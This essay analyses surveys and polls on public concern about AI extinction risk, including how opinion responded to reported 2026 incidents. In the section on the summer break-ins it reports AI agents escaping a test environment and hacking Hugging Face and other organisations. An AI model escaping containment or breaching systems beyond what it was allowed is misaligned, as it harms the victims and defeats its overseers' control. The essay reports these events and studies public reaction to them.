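Arguments about AI catastrophe can raise people's estimates of the risk, especially if they are new to the subject. A real incident may persuade some people who aren't moved by warnings. But after AI agents broke into several organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, people's answers changed little on the few questions that pollsters had asked both before and after.

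### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He spent 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

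Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Respondents gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. If rises and falls had been equally likely, 6 or fewer of the 35 changes would have been falls only about once in 17,000 times.

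People who knew less about the subject moved further. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

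Before the talk, people's estimates weren't significantly related to their familiarity, so a lower starting point doesn't seem to explain why newcomers' estimates moved further. A simpler explanation is that the others had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

The audience also became more confident in their estimates. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. That is a large gain after about an hour with one speaker, given how widely AI researchers disagree on the question.

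Views on priorities had less room to change, because 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Even before the talk, the audience was more likely to agree with this statement than American voters (70% in a 2023 poll) or Harvard undergraduates (about 40% in 2024).

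The study had no control group, so social pressure may explain some of the change. Forty people who answered the first survey didn't answer the second or couldn't be matched, and people unmoved by the talk may have been less likely to answer again. The speaker also co-wrote the study. The size of the change is uncertain because respondents chose ranges, most of them 20 points wide in the middle of the scale, so a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points. The second survey directly followed the talk, so it is unknown whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

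### Short readings for experts

Field used a stronger design on a more knowledgeable group, randomly assigning passages to AI experts. The passages included an excerpt on AI risk by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern rose slightly, but no passage had a statistically significant effect.

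Of the 111 experts, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups this small, the difference between two groups' final ratings has a margin of error of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading narrows that margin, but the experiment could still have missed a modest effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested alarming headlines on thousands of people and found that they raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by only a quarter of a point.

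Experts in Field's sample who were less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned. One such concept was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field leans towards thinking that teaching the concepts would raise concern, but some of the correlation could come from the tenth or so of the sample who worked on AI safety. They knew the vocabulary, and many had presumably chosen that work because they were worried.

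One expert complained that the passages offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts that extended a line on a graph. Readers with these objections might respond to a real incident.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people often learn the wrong lesson from near misses. In one experiment, people rated the manager of a fictional space mission, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. They rated the manager about as highly when luck alone had saved the mission as when it had simply succeeded, and lower when it failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive a Mars rover through a storm than people who did not, although both groups had the same information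 about the odds of damage.

A harmless outcome should reassure people only a little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that one in ten AI escapes ends in disaster and a 50% chance that none do. After one harmless escape, the probability they give the first view should fall from 50% to 47%. They have also learned that escapes happen, which may be more important.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed in 2012 that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Their experiments covered hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deepwater oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen felt safer and took fewer precautions. People took more precautions when the description made clear that disaster had almost happened. An incident therefore makes people less cautious if they credit good safeguards, rather than luck,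 for the escape. The participants were deciding about hazards they understood, so applying the result to public opinion about AI is an extrapolation.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither company knew about the attack at first, The Straits Times reports. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Nearly 700 agents coordinated it, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026).

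Other disclosures followed. At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Savannah Hulsey Pointer reported in The Epoch Times that agents from major technology firms had also breached the websites of research institutions and several government agencies. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

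People could see this near miss as a warning or as reassurance. Agents attacked another company for days before anyone traced them, and the victim raised the alarm, which suggests that luck helped limit the damage. But investigators did trace the agents, nobody died, and OpenAI later held back a product, which people could take as signs that the safeguards work. People could also come to expect nothing worse than this incident, as they do after small floods.

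One small study suggests that hearing about a possible AI catastrophe alarms people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that a message-testing firm held with American conservatives and liberals. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. In the first round, in late July, participants heard a case for worrying about catastrophe that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

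For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering. Many were horrified. Participants also began to bring up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, though the new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood.

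If the result is right, some people reject warnings about AI catastrophe because they have no example of one, and a single example can change their reaction. That would support both the absurdity heuristic and the no-precedent discount, at least among conservatives. But the evidence is weak. The firm published no ratings to back the claim, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. The second round's participants may also have differed from the first round's, or may have trusted a story more than they trusted three technology executives.

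Most participants had not heard of the break-in before they arrived, even though OpenAI had acknowledged it weeks earlier. An incident can't change the minds of people who don't know about it. If 30% of the country had heard of it and their concern had risen by ten points, the national figure would have risen by three points, which most polls could not distinguish from chance.

### The same questions before and after

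The nearest things to before-and-after comparisons are these:

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (Pew), or developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 63%, February 2026 | 64%, September 2026 |

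The Quinnipiac University Poll described its September figure as little changed. The figure had risen by 11 points in the year to March 2026, before the summer's break-ins. The question is also about AI's effect on daily life, and a person could find the break-ins alarming without expecting AI to make their own daily life worse.

The small rise in the Reuters/Ipsos figures could be chance. August is also the wrong starting point for measuring the effect of the break-in, because the break-in was already public in July. The comparison can reflect, at most, the effect of events between the two polls. The September figure was the highest since the pollster began asking in March, but if it had asked every month and opinion had never changed, the last of the seven results would still have been the highest about one time in seven.

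There is better evidence that the warnings reached people. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and 73% worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. These answers don't show how opinion had changed.

The third comparison is between polls by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and Pew Research Center. In the AP-NORC poll, from 24 to 28 September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Seven months earlier,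 63% had said "too quickly" in Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while the three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for unsure respondents. Among Pew respondents who expressed a view, 75% said "too quickly". The two polls therefore provide no evidence that Americans became more worried about the pace over the summer.

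They may hide a growing split between the parties. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. Differences between the pollsters could explain part of this, and some Republicans may have followed President Trump, who called the warnings a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH).

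Questions about extinction matter most here, but no pollster appears to have published comparable national figures for them from before and after the summer. YouGov's long-running question comes closest, though the summary of its September results gives no national figure and doesn't show how much of the rise in liberals' concern came after July.

Other polls were taken only before or only after the break-in. The Argument's survey on the likelihood of extinction came before it, while the polls by Politico, CBS News and ABC News date from September and October and used different questions. The British polls aren't directly comparable either. In a December survey of 1,287 adults, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but its September report of rising worry in Britain concerns the impact of AI more broadly.

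Two surveys provide suitable baselines. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans between 22 and 28 June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its second round of interviews on 19 July, the day before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If either organisation repeats its questions, it can compare answers from just before the news with answers from after it.

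### Separating one cause from another

Even a clear rise would be hard to explain, because between July and late September Americans could hear about the break-ins, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, warnings from AI developers, Amodei's essay in favour of a slower pace, and politicians' responses to all of these. According to The Blaze, Politico conducted its poll just as the warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines, so we can't tell from those interviews what the same people would have said after the break-in alone.

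If concern rose three points between a poll in June and a repeat in late September, the warnings might have added all three points and the break-ins none. Or the break-ins might have added five points and the companies' promises of caution subtracted two. Two polls can show only the total change. More polls would help separate the effects only if they were taken between the events, some of which were just days apart.

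The effect of each cause may also depend on the others. Hubinger's estimate that extinction within ten years is more than 10% likely may sound less absurd to someone who has just read about agents escaping from a test. The break-in may seem more serious because a researcher resigned. In the focus groups, the incident apparently made an older argument believable. If so, it makes little sense to ask how many points each cause contributed, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

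Random assignment can deal with this. It is practical because the public knows little about the break-in, but it will become harder as more people learn the story from the news. Researchers could take a representative sample and give one group a plain account of the break-in, another the developers' warnings, a third both and a fourth neither, then ask everyone for the probability of extinction. To test the near-miss theory, they could end half the accounts by describing how late anyone noticed the agents and the other half by describing how the companies contained them. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any alarm had faded, as it does among people who buy insurance after an earthquake.

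## Why do people who expect catastrophe not treat it as a priority?

Many Americans say AI could end humanity, but very few name it among the country's most pressing issues. The same is true of climate change and nuclear war, so the strangeness of an AI catastrophe is probably not the main reason. Experiments suggest that people's priorities depend little on how likely they think extinction is.

### One voter in four

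Jain describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% put AI among their two top issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. The headline said these voters "don't care", which is an overstatement, because the group would include someone who ranked AI third.

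The figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is about 7% of the voters who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% put AI in their top two. Because of rounding, the 7% figure could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even so, expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made little difference to whether a voter ranked it highly.

No pollster appears to have repeated the question in the autumn, so it isn't clear whether the gap has narrowed. Belief seems stable. In early October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

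Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote in the November midterm elections, a much larger share than 6%. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and the economy came first at 84%. But voters could call as many issues very important as they liked, and the 16 shares add up to 823%, so the average voter chose about eight. If voters had then picked two of their eight at random, about 11% would have picked AI. Most of the gap between 6% and 44% could therefore come from the question's format.

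Other autumn polls also show AI as a middling issue. In an AP-NORC poll from 8 to 12 October, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for the cost of living (National Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*). *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that when Reuters/Ipsos asked registered voters for their top issue just before the election, 48% said the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which left at most 13% for AI and all other issues combined.

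Some polls can't measure how many people consider AI their top issue because they don't offer it as an answer. The CNN Voter Poll, for example, listed six top issues, and AI wasn't one of them (Scripps News, *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*).

### Waiting until the danger feels real

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compares this with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning the ruling would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a leading issue only after a crisis.

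This is close to normalcy bias in the broad sense. The poll can't detect normalcy bias in the strict sense because it gave voters no warning to act on.

If voters ignore AI because extinction feels unreal, their more immediate fears about AI should still have made it a leading issue. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Yet few voters put AI first, whatever they fear about it. Some may count job losses from AI as an economic issue, so these rankings would understate how much AI matters to them.

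### Priorities that don't follow from beliefs

A more basic explanation is that people don't base their priorities on their estimates of risk. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested this for extinction from any cause in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In one American sample of 185 people, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%. The median person said the chance would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become the "very highest priority" of governments and society. For 71% of the sample, this threshold was higher than their own estimate. In a Chinese sample, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

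These people were consistent in not putting extinction first, because they didn't think it likely enough by their own standard. But 63% of the same American sample also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. People seem to agree with such a statement more readily when they don't have to weigh the issue against others. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

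People were divided over where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, compared with 2.29 if answers had been spread evenly over all eight places. Many people must therefore have put extinction near the top and many near the bottom.

Two experiments tested whether changing people's reasoning would change their priorities. In the first, 1,000 Americans said how likely a risk to everyone on Earth would have to be to become the highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. However, it had no significant effect on how people divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.54 without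 the city question and 0.64 with it.

In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. The training didn't change their priorities either. The two groups' averages were almost identical, at −0.69 and −0.68, even though the training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. If priorities followed from estimates, that drop should have made preventing extinction less of a priority for the trained group.

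Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. But the untrained groups in the two experiments averaged 0.54 and −0.68 on what the article describes as the same scale, a large difference for a fixed attitude. Participants estimated the chance of extinction after choosing their priorities in the first experiment, and before choosing them in the second. The order of the questions may have affected their priorities more than the lessons did.

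Some of the 27% in The Argument's poll may have had no settled opinion about extinction, and people don't base their politics on an answer they made up on the spot. But the experiments suggest that weakly held answers may not be the whole explanation, because even a real change in someone's estimate of the risk might not affect how they rank the issue.

### Competition among worries

Weber's idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, often called the "finite pool of worry", implies that worry about inflation and war could reduce worry about AI. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 Britons before and during the pandemic, in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that COVID-19 had reduced their concern about climate change. In 2023 Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues found more support for a limited pool of attention than for a limited pool of worry. People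 may think less often about an older problem while a new one fills the news, without becoming less worried about the older one.

Limited attention would fit the AI polls better, because concern about AI has stayed high while few people mention it unprompted. In July, Gallup asked 1,200 American adults to name the country's most important problem (Gallup, 2026). Fewer than 0.5% named the advancement of computers or technology, while 28% named the government or poor leadership.

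The war with Iran can't have pushed AI off that list, because fewer than 0.5% named technology even in January, the month before the war began. Mentions of war in the Middle East peaked at 8% in April, which was also the only month from January to July when technology reached 1%. These changes are too small to mean much, but they don't suggest that one worry was replacing the other. Older concerns, such as prices, may still keep people from naming AI.

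Asking people for their top two issues also provides poor evidence of a limited capacity for worry, because they can name only two however much they worry. Pew set no such limit, and voters rated about eight issues as very important.

### Do people grasp the scale?

Scope insensitivity could also keep people from putting the risk of extinction first. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as a city of a million, so someone who judged only by expected deaths and had a threshold of 20% for the city would have a threshold of 0.0025% for all of humanity. In Coleman and colleagues' experiment, the median threshold for extinction was 9.5% even among people who had just considered the city, so hardly anyone can have judged only by expected deaths.

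In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to study a different aspect of scale. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as the second best, and one that kills everyone as the worst. These participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the latter means judging extinction to be uniquely bad, presumably because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild.

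Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 Britons to five versions of the question, then repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who thought extinction was uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | Britons | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
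| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and humanity would otherwise have a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder was that humanity could recover from a disaster that left survivors and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. It doubled the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many hadn't been thinking about the future at all. Some may instead have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. The results for zebras and sterility suggest that immediate human deaths draw attention away from the loss of later generations, although the American result for sterility was not statistically significant.

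Among people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking thought extinction uniquely bad, even in the plain version, which included no reminder. The group was very small and its members had chosen this cause themselves, but their answers fit the idea that concern for the distant future motivates such work.

However, the majority's answer is correct if only deaths count. In a world of eight billion, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Neglect of the future also can't explain why AI ranks below fuel prices, because someone who gives no thought to future generations should still think the death of everyone alive is far worse than inflation.

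### Leaving it to others

People may think that prevention is possible but that they can't contribute much. In one of Coleman and colleagues' samples, 92% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. Another sample rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far different actors could meaningfully reduce that risk. Governments averaged 5.78, companies 4.87 and typical citizens 3.04.

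This could explain why few people join a campaign about extinction, but it's a weaker explanation for why people don't name AI as a top issue in a poll, which takes little effort. Voters who think only governments can reduce the risk also have a reason to judge politicians by it. To act on that, though, they need a candidate who offers something different on AI, and many may not have had one.

Leaving the problem to specialists can be reasonable. Few people name air safety as a top issue, because they trust others to deal with it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Their top choices were international scientific bodies, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns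 for limits on AI.

But most Americans don't seem to think the people in charge are dealing with AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Bryson Gillette reports that half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

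Delegation may explain more among Republicans, since only a third of them said the administration was taking the risks too lightly. In Pew's figures, 34% of Republicans called AI very important to their vote, compared with 54% of Democrats. The gap could be because Republicans trust the government to handle AI, or because they see less danger.

### Wanting something done

People can want a policy without ranking the issue first. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% said it was very important for the country to set guardrails. 47% said AI companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

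This is good evidence that most Americans don't dismiss the risks, though not necessarily the risk of extinction, because safety standards also protect people from fraud and bad medical advice. The strength of their support is less certain. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause in Bryson Gillette's survey and 48% favoured a pause in Politico's poll, but only 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an alternative. In these questions, the pollsters didn't ask people to give up anything obvious, such as money or a service they use.

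Data centres were one AI issue that did matter to voters at the polls. They were a major factor for more than half of voters in the November exit poll described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most voters opposed having one in their community, especially those who thought AI did more harm than good. In the autumn, Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby. People may find it easier to vote on a data centre than on a loss of control over AI, even if both worry them. But people also object to data centres for practical reasons, so these votes may have had little to do with catastrophe.

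### Nuclear war and climate change

If AI's novelty caused the gap, it should be smaller for older threats. The figures below don't show a smaller gap for those threats, though they come from different years and different questions.

| Threat | Concerned that it could end the human race (YouGov, April 2023) | Most important problem (Gallup, July 2026) | Very important to midterm vote (Pew, autumn 2026) |
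|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 46% | Under 0.5%, for all computers and technology | 44% |
| Climate change | 52% | 1%, including pollution and the environment | 41%, for environment and climate policy |
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | No separate category (2% named war in general) | No question |

Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, and climate change is already doing damage, yet hardly anyone names either as the country's most important problem. People can therefore fail to prioritize a catastrophe they expect even when the danger has a precedent. Human extinction would be unprecedented whatever the cause, and people may discount it for that reason, but this would apply to nuclear weapons and climate change as much as to AI.

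Climate change and AI differ more in their partisan gaps than in their totals. Sixty-six percent of people who supported Democratic candidates called environment and climate policy very important, compared with 15% of those who supported Republicans, a gap of 51 points. The gap for AI was 20 points. Voters' party may affect which catastrophe they treat as urgent at least as much as the threat itself does.

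### How to tell the explanations apart

Pollsters can't identify the cause by asking people once whether they expect catastrophe and once what their priorities are, because every explanation here predicts a gap between the two answers. The explanations differ on what would change how people rank the risk or get them to act.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | People who accept a specific warning, and think they could usefully act on it, still put off acting |
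| Weak opinions | People who repeat their estimate of extinction a month later rank AI higher than equally worried people whose answers change |
| Competing worries | AI rises in the rankings when other problems ease, although concern about AI stays the same |
| Scope insensitivity | AI ranks equally high whether people read that a disaster would kill a million or everyone |
| Low belief in one's own influence | AI becomes a higher priority when people learn of a step that would make a difference |
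| Delegation | AI becomes a higher priority when people learn that nobody is supervising the danger |

Researchers could test for normalcy bias directly by giving people a credible warning about a particular AI system and a simple way to respond, such as asking their representative to support an inspection before a fixed date. They would record who acted and how soon. They would also ask whether people believed the warning, thought the request would help, and expected others to deal with the problem, because those answers could reveal reasons for doing nothing other than normalcy bias.

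People who still delayed after the AI warning might just be busy. To test this, researchers could give a randomly chosen comparison group an equally credible warning about a familiar danger, such as a failing dam, with the same deadline and kind of request. If both groups delayed equally, ordinary procrastination would be enough to explain it. If the groups believed their warnings equally but the AI group delayed longer, that would be much better evidence that its members were assuming life would go on as usual.
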